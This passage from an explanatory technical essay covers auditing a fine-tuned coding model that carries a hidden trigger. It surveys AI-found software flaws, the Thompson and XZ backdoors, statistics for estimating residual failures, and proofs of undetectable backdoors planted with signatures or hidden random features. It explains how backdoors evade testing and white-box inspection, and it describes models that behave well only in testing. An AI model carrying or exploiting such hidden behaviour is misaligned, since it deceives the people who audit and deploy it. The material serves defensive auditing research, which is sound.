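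About a thousand runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, turned up a 27-year-old flaw that lets an attacker crash the machine over a network, and several dozen other findings, for less than $20,000 in total. The flaw depended on a combination of errors. OpenBSD failed to check the start of a range of numbers, which was normally harmless. But a start value about two billion away from the expected range made a later calculation overflow, so the system treated the value as both too low and too high.

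The model also found a flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video program. The underlying mistake dates from 2003 and became exploitable only when developers reorganized the code in 2010. Since then, reviewers had missed it, and so had fuzzers, which are programs that feed software millions of random inputs and watch for crashes.

Experts can find several flaws in one piece of software and still miss another, as happened with server firmware, the software that starts a computer. Quarkslab's *PixieFAIL* describes nine flaws, made public in January 2024, in the network package of EDK II, which most hardware makers use as the basis for their firmware. According to The Hacker News' *Google and Anthropic AI Found an 18-Year-Old UEFI Flaw* (2026), the same package also contained a flaw from 2008 that lets an attacker run code before the operating system loads. Google found it with AI in May 2026, and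 an Anthropic model found it independently in September. The package had had no designated maintainer since 2023.

Sabin (2026), in *AI uncovers massive flaw in web's foundational code*, reports that researchers working partly with an OpenAI model found two critical, decades-old flaws in PHP, a programming language used by nearly 70% of websites. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws* adds that the researchers took two weeks to build working exploits from a two-year-old bug that had stumped human developers. People sometimes know about a fault but haven't worked out what it makes possible.

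TechSpot (2026) reports that the number of vulnerabilities fixed in each Linux kernel release rose from about 500 to nearly 2,000 as AI searches spread. In *A thousand fewer paths to root*, OpenAI describes a single run that confirmed 948 flaws in the kernel, each of which could give an ordinary user greater privileges, and wrote patches for them. The run cost $1.2 million, or about $1,270 per flaw.

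Most of this increase probably reflects better searching, since many of the flaws are old. People who examined OpenBSD or FFmpeg and reported nothing may have been honest about what their methods could find. A clean result on a language model is also limited to what the tools of its day could find, so auditors should repeat the search when much better tools appear. Finding many flaws doesn't show that the search is complete. Estimating how many remain requires statistical assumptions about how they compare with the ones already found.

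In these searches, Carlini and colleagues could confirm memory errors with a tool that detects them reliably, and all 112 bugs that an earlier model reported in Firefox were real. No such tool exists for hidden behaviors, so auditors have to sort real findings from false alarms themselves.

Patching a flaw doesn't repair the copies already in use. Anthropic's *Finding and fixing an 18-year-old vulnerability in server firmware* (2026) warns that the EDK II fix could take months to reach deployed machines. The chip designer ARM fixed a flaw in its graphics driver in October 2022, researchers found attackers exploiting it on Android phones in November, and Android didn't include the fix until the following April. If the software company had given the coding model to partners who fine-tuned their own versions, each version would need its own repair and retest.

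### Rebuilding after a deliberate implant

Most of the flaws discussed so far were accidents, but a person who plants a backdoor may plant several, hide them, and alter the tools that could reveal them. Incident responders therefore often replace a compromised system instead of trying to clean it.

In a NIST guide to handling malware, Souppaya and Scarfone (2013) advise rebuilding a computer if an attacker gained administrator-level access, if malicious software replaced system files, or if the machine is unstable after cleaning. They consider cleaning enough for less serious infections. Rebuilding usually means erasing the machine, reinstalling its software from a trusted source, and restoring the user's files from a backup, so responders don't have to find every change the attacker made.

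The source and the tools still have to be trustworthy. The EDK II flaw, for example, was in the code that lets companies reinstall servers over a network, so an attacker on that network could have interfered with the reinstallation.

Ken Thompson described a more troubling possibility in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. A compiler is a program that translates source code, which people can read, into the instructions that a computer runs. Thompson's attack has three steps:

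1. Change the compiler so that, whenever it translates the login program, it adds a secret password that always works. The login program's own source code stays clean.
2. Add a second rule, so that whenever the compiler translates a new version of itself, it inserts both rules into the result.
3. Translate this compiler once, then delete both rules from its source code.

Now the source code of both programs is clean, so reading every line of it would not reveal the rules, but the working compiler still contains them. Anyone who rebuilds the compiler from clean source needs an existing compiler to do it, and if they use this one, it puts the rules back.

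David A. Wheeler developed a check, called diverse double-compiling, in a 2005 paper and a 2009 dissertation. It needs a second compiler T, from a different origin. Let A be the suspect compiler, s its source code, and C(s, X) the program that results from translating s with compiler X. The auditor computes

B₁ = C(s, T)

B₂ = C(s, B₁)

and compares B₂ with A, bit for bit. Because T and A translate in different ways, B₁ won't look like A. But B₁ comes from the same source code, so it should translate programs exactly as an honest A would. If A is honest and was built from s by a copy of itself, B₂ will be identical to A. If A contains Thompson's rules, B₂ will lack them, and the two will differ.

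The check works only if compiling the same code always gives the same result. T doesn't have to be perfect, but it mustn't contain an implant that affects the compiler being checked. A match shows only that A corresponds to its source code, so someone still has to read the source. Wheeler applied the check successfully to GCC, a major compiler, and used it to detect a deliberate implant in a Lisp compiler.

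### The XZ backdoor

In March 2024, the engineer Andres Freund noticed that remote logins to a test machine took about half a second longer than usual. He traced the delay to XZ Utils, a compression program included in most versions of Linux. A contributor using the name Jia Tan had spent more than two years gaining its maintainer's trust before adding a backdoor to versions 5.6.0 and 5.6.1. On some systems, the backdoor let the holder of a secret key run commands through the remote login service.

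The malicious code was hidden in files that looked like test data. The script that extracted it was in the released packages but not in the repository where developers normally read the code. Wheeler's check wouldn't have caught this, because the tampering was in the materials the compiler worked from, not in the compiler itself. Comparing the released packages with the repository would have exposed the script.

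Few responders tried to remove the backdoor from the affected versions. The US cybersecurity agency CISA advised people to go back to an uncompromised version, such as 5.4.6. Canonical, which makes Ubuntu Linux, discarded every package it had built for its upcoming release since the malicious code arrived and rebuilt them all on newly prepared machines. The openSUSE project advised some users whose machines accepted remote logins from the internet to reinstall completely.

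Jia Tan had contributed to XZ for years before adding the backdoor, so some Debian contributors wanted to return to code from before Jia Tan's involvement. Their caution was reasonable, because reviewers soon found a second piece of sabotage, a stray period in a build file that had switched off a security feature limiting what the program can do. Testing whether the login backdoor still worked would not have revealed it.

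### How far the comparison holds for models

The software company could follow the same rule by discarding the coding model and going back to the general model it was built from. This would remove both triggers if they came from the company's fine-tuning, but not if the general model already contained them. The company may have no way of knowing what happened when someone else trained that model.

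The company would then have to fine-tune the general model again. A compiler's source code specifies what the program does, so programmers can find a malicious line and delete it. Training data are a weaker equivalent of source code because the model's behavior depends on patterns across many examples, and the new model will learn the same fault from any flawed examples the company overlooks.

Wheeler's comparison doesn't carry over easily, either. Two training runs on the same data usually start from different random choices or process the examples in a different order, and small rounding differences between machines add up. Two runs without an implant can therefore produce different weights throughout, so a mismatch wouldn't reveal an implant. The company could compare the two models' behavior instead, but it would again have to choose which prompts to test. Root-cause analysis is also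 harder, because auditors can't point to a line in the weights the way Stone could point to the change that reopened the Safari flaw.

In one respect, hidden behaviors may be easier to remove from models than flaws are from software. Patching one copy of a programming error normally leaves the other copies unchanged, whereas training a model to ignore one trigger sometimes suppresses others that share its internal mechanisms. Auditors can't count on this effect, but because of it, the rate at which software flaws survive a repair doesn't predict the rate for models.

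Thompson's attack has a close counterpart in models that learn from other models' output. In *Homeopathic Learning*, one copy of a model was trained on lists of numbers written by a German-speaking copy. It learned to answer some questions in German, even though the lists contained no German. The coding model has been writing code for the company for months, including flawed code for Merrow Shipping, and much of that code is now in the company's files. If the company retrains on those files, the old model's code will help train its replacement. The safest course is to retrain only on code from before the coding model went into service, after checking that this older code doesn't contain the flawed examples. Scanning the newer files for the database flaw would catch the obvious examples, but it might not remove everything the old model could pass on.

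## What a run of clean tests can show

After the repair, the coding model's auditors ran a few thousand ordinary requests and found no flawed code. This doesn't prove that the behavior is gone, since careful reviewers can miss a flaw for a long time, as OpenBSD's reviewers did with a serious one for 27 years. Auditors can use statistics to estimate how often the model might still write flawed code, but the estimate depends on where the tests came from and which flaws they could detect.

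### The rule of three

Suppose a repaired model fails on a share p of all prompts, and auditors test n prompts chosen at random. The chance that every test comes out clean is (1 − p)ⁿ, which shrinks as p grows. The auditors can therefore ask how large p could be before a clean run became surprising. If surprising means a chance below 5%, they solve

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

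p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, if a model passes n tests without a failure, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is about 3/n. Iwahana and colleagues measured some jailbreak rates of 0% on 99 prompts, so the true rates could be as high as about 3%. To show that a model fails less than once in a million prompts, auditors would need about three million clean tests.

Published safety results often rest on far fewer runs. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) cites a study in which a version of OpenAI's o4-mini showed no misgrading in 2,800 runs. The upper limit on its misgrading rate is therefore about 0.11%, or one run in 930.

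The 95% is how often the method gives a correct limit, not the probability that a particular model's failure rate is below that limit. If the true rate were 3/n, about one in twenty runs of n tests would still be clean by luck. The rule also assumes that the tests are independent and that the checker recognizes every failure. If a code scanner catches only 80% of flawed code, the limit rises to 3/(0.8n).

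The most important assumption for the coding model is that the test prompts resemble real use. The auditors' ordinary requests contained no client names. If they had instead drawn 3,000 requests from the company's logs, where one in 200 mentions Merrow Shipping, about 15 would have contained the trigger. A trigger that works nine times in ten would almost certainly have produced the hidden behavior at least once.

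### Laplace's rule

The rule of three gives a limit, whereas Laplace's rule gives a single best guess. It begins by treating every failure rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After n clean tests, each rate p gets a weight of (1 − p)ⁿ, the chance that it would have produced those tests. The weighted average is

∫ p(1 − p)ⁿ dp / ∫ (1 − p)ⁿ dp = 1/(n + 2)

| Clean tests | 95% upper limit | Laplace's estimate |
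|---|---|---|
| 99 | 3.0% | 0.99% |
| 2,800 | 0.11% | 0.036% |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in a million | 1 in 3 million |

Under the same starting assumption, the chance that the next m uses will all be clean is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). After 3,000 clean tests, there is an even chance of at least one failure in the next 3,000 uses. The chance that the next 300,000 uses will all be clean is about 1%.

Laplace's rule is too pessimistic for a model that may have nothing wrong with it. The rule spreads the initial probability over all possible failure rates and gives none to a rate of exactly zero, so it predicts that the model will eventually fail however many tests come out clean. Auditors who think the repair may have worked completely need a calculation that gives some initial probability to a failure rate of zero.

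### Testing as species discovery

Both rules depend only on the number of tests, not on what the model did in them. But if new kinds of behavior keep appearing during testing, even harmless ones, that is a sign that others remain unseen.

Ecologists have the same problem when they survey a rainforest. Their sample contains some species many times and others only once, and they want to know how many species they missed. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) treats software testing as this kind of survey. Each test input is like a sampled animal, and the program's behavior on that input, such as the path it takes through the code, is like the animal's species.

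The main tool is the Good-Turing estimate, which The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* traces to Alan Turing and I. J. Good's work on the German navy's Enigma cipher. If f₁ is the number of species seen exactly once in n tests, the chance that the next test shows a new species is about

f₁/n

We can see why by setting aside one test and checking whether its species appears among the others. It will be missing only if that species occurred once, so the share of tests that would count as discoveries is f₁/n. If no test has exposed a fault, any fault would be a new species, so the chance that the next test exposes one is no higher than the chance that it finds a new species.

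Suppose the coding model's auditors sort its answers to 2,000 requests into 140 ways of handling a visitor's input. Twelve of these ways occur once and six occur twice. The chance that the next answer will use a new way is about 12/2,000, or 0.6%. A formula by the statistician Anne Chao estimates the number of unseen species as f₁²/(2f₂), where f₁ is the number of species seen once and f₂ is the number seen twice. Treating each way as a species gives 12²/(2 × 6), or an estimated 12 more ways that the auditors haven't seen.

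For the same test, the rule of three gives a tighter upper bound, 0.15%, than the Good-Turing figure. The Good-Turing figure is useful for judging whether more tests of the same kind are worth running. If f₁ falls close to zero, those tests have little left to reveal, and auditors should switch to a different kind. The figure also depends on what the auditors count as a separate kind of behavior.

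Many programmers doubt that test results generalize to untested inputs, because software can behave normally on one input and fail on a similar one. It is easy to write a program with a branch that almost no input reaches. Böhme (2018) replies in *Assurance in Software Testing* that typical programs don't have such branches. Estimates that generalized from tested inputs to untested ones did well when Böhme ran a fuzzer on six real programs for a total of 8.2 months. This answer is reasonable for accidental bugs but not for a backdoor, which is a branch that almost no input reaches, perhaps because someone designed it that way.

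### When earlier results guide the search

The Good-Turing estimate assumes that every test comes from the same source, but most modern fuzzers break this assumption. When an input reaches new code, the fuzzer keeps it and tries variations on it, so the fuzzer's chance of reaching a particular bug rises as the search goes on. Counts that include tests from the earlier, weaker search therefore make the remaining risk look too small.

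Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, call this adaptive bias. They found that the standard estimates of residual risk were substantially too low in guided searches, and an engineer who relied on them might stop orders of magnitude too early. Auditors of language models usually search this way too. An agent that gets a suspicious answer asks more questions like the one that produced it, so its questions aren't a random sample.

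With purely random tests, the estimate tends to be too high instead. *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) describes a program in which the hundredth test reaches a new region and covers about a thousand new pieces of code at once. The Good-Turing estimate jumps to 10.21, which is too large to be a probability. Lee and Böhme instead count the tests that contain something seen only once, which gives 3/100. On real programs, this reduced the typical error to a fifth of its previous size. Overestimates waste auditors' time, but underestimates lead them to declare a model clean too early.

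One proposed remedy for guided searches is to wait until f₁ equals f₂, when the guidance supposedly has little effect left. *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing* (Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues, 2026) sets out a plan to test this on programs whose reachable code is known in advance. A simpler check, from *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing* (Liyanage, Attanayake and colleagues, 2025), is to group the same tests into larger or smaller batches and recalculate the estimate, which is unreliable if it changes much.

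Auditors can use a guided search to find faults, then estimate the failure rate separately, using a fresh random sample whose size they set in advance.

### Estimating what a search has missed

Auditors can use seeded controls to estimate how many mechanisms a search has missed. Suppose the search finds 15 of 20 planted triggers, a detection rate of 75%. If it also finds three triggers that the auditors did not plant, and these were about as hard to find as the planted ones, the estimated total of such triggers is 3/0.75 = 4, with one still unfound.

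Software testers make many small artificial changes to a program and count how many their tests miss. *Mutation Analysis* (2022) calls this the best available estimate of the defects that testing leaves behind. The count can rank programs by how many defects are likely to remain, but it doesn't give the actual number. Tools can make these changes automatically in almost any programming language, but planting a trigger in a language model takes a training run, so auditors will usually have only a few planted triggers to test with.

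Testing a search on only a few planted triggers leaves its detection rate uncertain. If the search finds all ten of ten planted triggers, its miss rate could still be as high as 26% at 95% confidence, by the exact version of the rule of three.

Capture-recapture needs no planted faults, only two teams that search independently. Suppose one team finds six mechanisms, the other finds five, and three appear on both lists. The second team found three of the first team's six, which suggests that it finds about half of what is there. Its five mechanisms would then be half of the total:

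6 × 5 / 3 = 10

Together, the teams found 6 + 5 − 3 = 8 different mechanisms, so two remain.

With such small numbers, the estimate is sensitive to the overlap. It would be 15 with two mechanisms in common and 7.5 with four. The overlap also depends on whether the auditors count "2027" and "FY27" as the same trigger.

A deeper problem is that the teams may share blind spots. Suppose a model has 20 mechanisms, and each team has a 50% chance of finding each of ten of them and a 5% chance of finding each of the other ten. On average, each team will find 5.5 mechanisms, with about 2.5 in common, and the formula will give a total of about 12. The search looks more thorough than it was because both teams tend to find the same easy mechanisms. Mechanisms that neither team could ever find don't affect the calculation.

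Teams that deliberately use different methods can produce the opposite error, which is safer. If one team only chats with the model and the other only reads its activations, their lists may hardly overlap, and the estimate will be too high.

Spring (2023), in *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems*, objects to counting remaining faults. Drawing on a theorem that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary program has a given interesting property, and on related results, Spring concludes that undiscovered vulnerabilities are in practice unlimited, so asking how many remain isn't a well-formed question. Spring recommends continuing good engineering but investing more in quick repairs and in systems that withstand attack.

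The theorem doesn't apply directly to a language model that reads prompts of limited length, because the number of possible prompts is finite. But that number is so large that the practical conclusion may still hold. The objection is much weaker against measuring a failure rate, because how often the model writes this flaw for these users has a definite value, even though the number of remaining triggers may not.

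### From a clean audit to a probability

Auditors usually want to know how likely it is that a second mechanism remains. To calculate this, they need a starting estimate π, from before the search, and the detection rate d. If the model has a second mechanism, k independent audits all miss it with probability (1 − d)ᵏ. If it has none, every audit comes out clean, assuming that the auditors check each report and discard the false alarms. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a mechanism remains after k clean audits is

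π(1 − d)ᵏ / [π(1 − d)ᵏ + (1 − π)]

An auditor might start with a 30% estimate that the hidden behavior remains and have a 58% chance of detecting it in each audit, the average for the best tool in AuditBench. One clean audit lowers the estimate to 0.3 × 0.42 / (0.3 × 0.42 + 0.7), or about 15%. A second independent clean audit lowers it to 7%, and getting below 1% takes five in total.

If the second audit uses the same tools and has exactly the same blind spots as the first, it will miss whatever the first one missed, so a clean result leaves the probability at 15%.

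Real audits fall between these cases even when different people run them, because some mechanisms are harder for everyone to find. The 58% is an average of about 85% for models trained on documents and 31% for models trained on demonstrations. If a remaining mechanism is equally likely to be of either kind, two clean audits leave a nearly 10% chance that one remains, instead of 7%. Five leave about 3%, instead of the 0.6% expected from independent audits. After several clean audits, any mechanism that remains is probably one of the hard ones, so each further audit of the same kind helps less. The 31% rate suits the coding model better, and at that rate one clean audit leaves a 23% chance that a mechanism remains.

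The starting estimate matters just as much, and no one has measured how often repaired models keep a second mechanism.

| Estimate before the search | After one clean audit | After two independent clean audits |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.5% | 1.9% |
| 30% | 15% | 7% |
| 60% | 39% | 21% |

Auditors can avoid arguing over the first column by reporting how much the search should change a reader's estimate. At a detection rate of 58%, each independent clean audit multiplies the odds that a mechanism remains by 0.42, whatever the reader's starting estimate.

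### When another test costs more than it is worth

Testers can instead stop when another test is no longer worth its cost. In *AdaStop* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026), checking one more input costs c and finding a fault is worth v. If the next input has a probability p of revealing a fault, checking it is worthwhile as long as v × p is greater than c, so the tester should stop when p falls to c/v. If each check costs $1 and finding a fault is worth $20, the tester should stop when p falls to 5%.

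The researchers tested this on image classifiers, where a fault is a wrong answer. They sorted the images from least to most certain for the classifier, then compared four criteria for stopping. The table gives results for one classifier that made 1,196 mistakes on 10,000 images.

| Criterion | When testing stops | Images checked | Faults found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Fault rate in the last 20 images falls below 5% | 23.5% | 79.0% |
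| Patience | As above, then five more images without a rise | 27.6% | 85.4% |
| Clean run | 50 images in a row without a fault | 32.9% | 90.1% |
| Clean run | 100 images in a row without a fault | 56.1% | 98.8% |
| Confidence | Upper limit of a 90% interval for the rate falls below 5% | 60.3% | 99.0% |

At these prices, stopping after 50 clean images gave the best return, and checking everything gave the worst. That is useful for someone looking for ordinary mistakes, but less reassuring for an auditor who wants to declare that nothing remains, because the threshold criterion missed 251 faults and even the most cautious criterion missed about 12.

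The threshold criterion is also weaker than it sounds. One fault in 20 images is exactly 5%, so the measured rate falls below 5% only when the last 20 images have no faults. The criterion is therefore met after 20 clean images in a row, and a single run of that length is compatible with a true fault rate of 14%. This explains why Shen and colleagues got the same stopping point with every threshold from 1% to 5%.

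Checking after every image makes a lucky run more likely. When the researchers put the images in random order, the fault rate stayed at about 12%, yet testing under the threshold criterion stopped after about 1% of the images, with about 1% of the faults found. At that fault rate, a run of 20 clean images occurs by chance after about 100 images on average. Auditors who keep testing until they get a clean run of a set length will eventually get one, so the rule of three applies only if they fixed the number of tests in advance.

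The method relies on faults becoming rarer as testing continues. Shen and colleagues warn that this may not hold for adversarial inputs, where faults can appear among images the classifier seems sure about. Backdoors are likely to cause this problem because training teaches the model to give the planted answer confidently. Sorting by uncertainty could then put the triggered inputs last, after testing has stopped.

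### Triggers that random tests don't contain

Random tests measure an average over many prompts, so they reveal little about a backdoor whose trigger almost never appears in them. To have a 95% chance of including one particular four-token phrase, auditors would have to try about 2 × 10¹⁹ random ones, which would take 600 years at a billion a second. Tests drawn from real use also miss the backdoor if nobody uses the phrase. But an attacker who knows the phrase can put it in every prompt, and the model then fails at the full attack success rate.

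A clean result from three million random prompts therefore sets no limit on the harm this attacker can do.

Auditors can learn more by choosing how often each possible trigger appears in their tests. Suppose the software company has 300 clients. If the auditors write 30 coding requests for each one, they need 9,000 tests, and a clean result limits the failure rate for each client to about 10%. These tests would almost certainly reveal the Merrow Shipping trigger, which causes a failure nine times in ten. Testing a few thousand general requests took nearly as much work and did not reveal it.

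The same approach works for years, programming languages, file names or anything else that auditors can list. Combinations require more tests. Testing every client with each of 20 years, again with 30 requests per pair, takes 180,000 tests. A list helps only with the kinds of triggers somebody thought to include, which excludes most of what an attacker might choose.

### Estimating failures too rare to observe

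Researchers have developed ways to estimate failure rates far below what direct testing can measure. These methods address two cases, one where a model rarely gives a bad answer to a particular prompt and one where it reliably gives a bad answer to a rare prompt.

Checking only one answer per request can miss harmful behavior. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five models. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model complied with 1.6% of the requests when it gave only its most likely answer. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, it complied at least once for 74.0% of the requests.

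To estimate such rates without so many samples, they use importance sampling. They alter the model's activations to make harmful answers common, sample from this altered model, and then correct for the change. Each harmful answer counts only as much as

(its probability in the real model) / (its probability in the altered model)

Suppose half of the altered model's answers are harmful, and each is 5,000 times less likely in the original model. The estimated rate for the original is then 0.5/5,000, or one in 10,000. On the researchers' benchmarks, this method matched direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample from the original model instead of an altered one, and repeatedly shift effort toward partial answers that seem likely to end in failure.

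At rates this low, the checker's mistakes matter. If it wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000, a perfectly safe model will seem to fail at that rate.

Reichherzer and colleagues' method, ALE, suits auditors who have repaired a model, because it uses the versions from before and after the repair. Their main example is a Qwen model fine-tuned to compare secret codes without leaking information through timing. Typically, neither version fails in 2,000 attempts, so direct testing can't show whether the fine-tuning helped.

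ALE reverses the effect of the fine-tuning and exaggerates it. For each possible next word, it calculates

log p_α = log p_before + α × (log p_before − log p_after) + constant

Setting α to −1 gives the repaired model, and 0 gives the earlier one. Positive values push the model further from the repair, which makes failures common. At α = 4.5, the example model failed in 124 of 1,024 attempts. Over much of the range, the logarithm of the failure rate follows a nearly straight line, so the researchers extend the line back to −1. They get its slope by calculating how quickly each of the 124 failures becomes more probable as α rises.

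Of 41 estimates, 37 came within a factor of three of the rate measured by direct testing, for rates as low as a few in 100,000. The coding model's auditors could use this method to check whether the true attack success rate for 2027 is one in 10,000 rather than the measured 0. The method can still miss kinds of failure that the exaggerated model rarely produces. For this reason, the importance sampling estimate in one coding task was little more than 1% of the true rate, though the straight line came close. In another task, the straight-line estimate was only an eighth of the true rate.

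All of these methods start from prompts that the auditors already have. If one of those prompts mentioned Merrow Shipping, the auditors would see the flaw at once without a special method, but if none did, there may be no failure to amplify.

Forecasting methods try to predict what will happen with more prompts than anyone has tested. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measure how likely each test prompt is to produce a bad answer, then study how the highest of these probabilities, Q, grows with the number of prompts n. They find that it roughly follows

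−ln Q = C × n^(−k)

where C and k are constants that they fit to the ten most dangerous prompts. For example, if the worst prompt in 10 has a probability of one in a million, and the worst in 100 has one in 10,000, the formula predicts about 0.2% for the worst in 1,000 and 6.5% for the worst in 100,000. When the researchers used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten.

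The forecasts work only if test prompts and later prompts come from the same source and the probability of the hidden behavior rises gradually from one prompt to the next. A precise trigger breaks the second condition. The probability might be near zero for every prompt without Merrow Shipping and 0.9 for every prompt with it, with no intermediate values to warn auditors of the jump. A loosely learned trigger is easier to forecast because near misses such as 2028 would also raise the probability, unless adversarial training has already removed that effect.

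Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics behind these forecasts, has a mixed record as a guide to when testing can stop. In *Risk Estimation in Differential Fuzzing via Extreme Value Theory*, Baez, Frias and colleagues (2025) used it to decide when to end searches for timing leaks in Java programs. It beat simpler statistical methods in 14.3% of cases and tied with them in 64.2%.

The methods most relevant to unknown triggers estimate how often rare prompts cause a given output. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) studied outputs that occur once in every 100,000 to one billion random prompts. They found the true rates by running about four billion prompts through small models, then limited each method to about 65,000 runs.

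Some of their methods search for prompts that produce the output and correct for how unlikely those prompts are. These were the most accurate overall, but like any search, they can fail to find a prompt that works, and then they estimate a rate of zero. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) reports that this often happens with the rarest outputs.

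Auditors can instead estimate the rate of a rare output from the model's activations, without finding a prompt that produces it. One of Wu and Hilton's methods splits the activations from each of n prompts into two parts and recombines every first part with every second part. This gives n² artificial activations, some of which may produce the rare output even though none of the real prompts did. The method assumes that the two parts vary independently, which isn't quite true, and Parulekar and Liu found that it tends to overestimate how often rare outputs occur.

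Their own method moves toward the rare output in stages, each time keeping the activations that come closest and varying them. This breaks a one-in-a-billion chance into nine successive steps, each with a chance of about one in ten. The method was less biased in most of their comparisons. They note that auditors checking for catastrophic failures might still prefer a method that tends to overestimate the probability.

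Wu and Hilton suggest using such methods on models that might behave well only in testing. Auditors would define a distribution of prompts that gives every prompt the model could receive in real use some probability, however small, and then estimate whether the model would ever do something catastrophic. This would address secret triggers because auditors wouldn't have to find them. So far, both groups have tested their methods only on models with one to four layers and on outputs a single token long, while the coding model's flaw takes several lines of code to appear.

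## What has been proved about detecting and removing backdoors

Estimates of rare failures depend on which prompts or activations the auditors sample, whereas a mathematical proof can cover every possible test within stated limits. Researchers have proved that some backdoors cannot be detected by any efficient method, and that a defender can sometimes remove a backdoor without detecting it. Efficient here means that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, which rules out trying every possible trigger. Most of the proofs concern classifiers or other models that take a list of numbers as input, so they apply to the coding model only by analogy.

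### A backdoor that no querying can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company wants to sell approvals on the side, so it needs a way to alter any application slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the amount, so that the model approves it. The company uses a secret key to calculate a different alteration for each application, so this trigger, unlike the year 2027, isn't a fixed word.

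A simple version uses a checksum. The company divides the numbers in an application into 256 groups and checks whether each group has an odd or even number of entries that are zero or above. The model behaves normally unless the pattern of odd and even counts matches a secret pattern, which happens by chance with probability 2⁻²⁵⁶. To activate the backdoor, the company changes the sign of at most one number per group, plus one more that sets the answer it wants. But anyone who reads the network can find the secret pattern and use it too.

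A digital signature removes this weakness. The holder of a secret signing key can compute a signature for any message, and anyone with the matching public key can check it, but no efficient method can forge a signature without the signing key. The company treats part of each application as a message w, one bit y as the decision it wants, and another part as a signature σ. If h is the honest model, the backdoored model is

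h̃(w, y, σ) = (−1)^y if σ is a valid signature of (w, y), and h(w, y, σ) otherwise

Auditors who can only query the backdoored model would have to forge a signature to find an input on which it differs from the original model h. The backdoor is therefore black-box undetectable, meaning that no efficient method can distinguish the two models by their answers. The proof applies to any model and assumes only that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse.

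Auditors who can read the weights have an advantage, because they may notice that the network contains a signature checker and remove it. They still can't find an input that triggers it, and seeing examples of such inputs wouldn't help them construct a new one, a property that Goldwasser and colleagues call non-replicability. If the bank caught and blocked a hundred doctored applications, it would be no closer to finding the other inputs that trigger the backdoor.

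### Hiding a backdoor in random numbers

White-box undetectability is a stronger property. It means that no efficient method can distinguish the backdoored model from an honest one even with all the weights. Goldwasser and colleagues prove it for random Fourier features, a method that trains a small network of the form

h(x) = sign( Σ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ)) )

In honest training, each gᵢ is a list of random numbers from a normal distribution. These lists stay fixed, and training adjusts only the weights wᵢ. A dishonest trainer picks a secret list k and draws each gᵢ so that gᵢ·k is very close to a whole number plus one half. Adding k to an input then moves every cosine by half a cycle, and

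cos(2π(a + ½)) = −cos(2πa)

Every term in the sum changes sign, so the model's answer flips.

No efficient test can distinguish the altered lists from normally distributed ones, provided that certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, can't be solved efficiently. Encryption designed to withstand quantum computers relies on the same problems being hard.

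The trainer only has to tamper with the random numbers and can otherwise run the prescribed program on the prescribed data, so inspecting the data and the training code would not reveal the backdoor. But this backdoor is easy to copy, because anyone who has an input and its altered version can subtract one from the other to get k, then apply k to any other input. Auditors who found one such pair could use k to recognize the others.

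### Backdoors that further training can't change

Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that anyone can convert a neural network into one that computes exactly the same function but doesn't change under further training. The new network has one more layer and is larger by a constant factor. It includes a kind of error correction, so changing any single weight doesn't affect the output. Gradient descent adjusts each weight according to how a tiny change in it would affect the network's error. Here that effect is always zero, so training doesn't change any of the weights, whatever the data.

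A malicious trainer could use this to protect a signature backdoor from corrective training. The protection would be easy to notice, though, because a bank that fine-tuned the model on its own customers' data would find the model unchanged. The theorem shows that a backdoor can in principle survive further training, but not how often ordinary backdoors do. Some of the language model backdoors in the sleeper agent replications disappeared after training on everyday answers. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether a backdoor hidden in the random features could also be made to last.

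### Networks that are almost identical statistically

The white-box guarantee for random features holds only against efficient methods. In July 2026, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, described a backdoor that even unlimited computing power can barely detect. It works in deep networks that meet three conditions:

- The first layer multiplies the input by a fixed table A of normally distributed random numbers. This reduces the n numbers in the input to a smaller number m, and training never changes the table.
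- The later layers don't stretch or shrink distances too much, so that inputs far apart after the first layer stay fairly far apart in the output, and close ones stay close.
- The inputs are whole numbers in a limited range, like the brightness values of pixels.

The trainer picks a secret list z whose n entries are all +1 or −1, then draws each row of A so that its product with z is almost zero. For any input x,

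A(x + z) = Ax + Az ≈ Ax

The network therefore gives nearly the same output for x and x + z, which could, for example, produce a false match in a system that compares photographs. This backdoor doesn't let the attacker choose an answer.

The statistical measure is total variation distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap. For the honest and backdoored networks, including all their weights, the distance is at most about

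√(m/n)

apart from constant and logarithmic factors. Suppose an auditor receives one of the two networks with equal probability and has to say which it is. The chance of being right is at most one half plus half the distance. If n is 10,000 times m, the distance is about 0.01 and the auditor is right at most about 50.5% of the time.

Bogdanov and colleagues also show that the bound can't be much lower. Because the trainer has forced A to be almost zero along one direction, the squares of its entries add up to slightly less than usual. An auditor who computes this sum gains about as much information as the bound allows.

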